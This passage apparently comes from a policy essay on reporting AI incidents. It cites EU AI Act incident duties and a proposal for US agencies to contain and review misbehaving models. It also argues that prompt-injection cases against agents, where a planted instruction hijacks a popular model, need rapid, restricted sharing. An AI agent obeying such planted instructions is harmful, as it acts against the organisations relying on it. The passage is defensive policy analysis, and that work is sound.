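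Ezell and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. A draft of the accompanying code of practice asked for the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, but when they wrote in 2025 the EU had not explained how to do that analysis. For US government agencies, Pistillo and colleagues want a programme that defines which behaviour disqualifies a model from access and sets rules for containing it, withdrawing its authority and conducting a formal review.

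Cases involving agents need to be shared faster than cases involving human insiders. An account of a saboteur's methods is still useful a year later, because the saboteur works for one employer at a time. A planted instruction that works on a popular model may work at thousands of organisations the same afternoon. Those organisations need a warning within hours that names the model version, the kind of document involved and the permission to switch off, even if the full report takes months. The text of the attack should go only to people who need it for testing, because others could use it.
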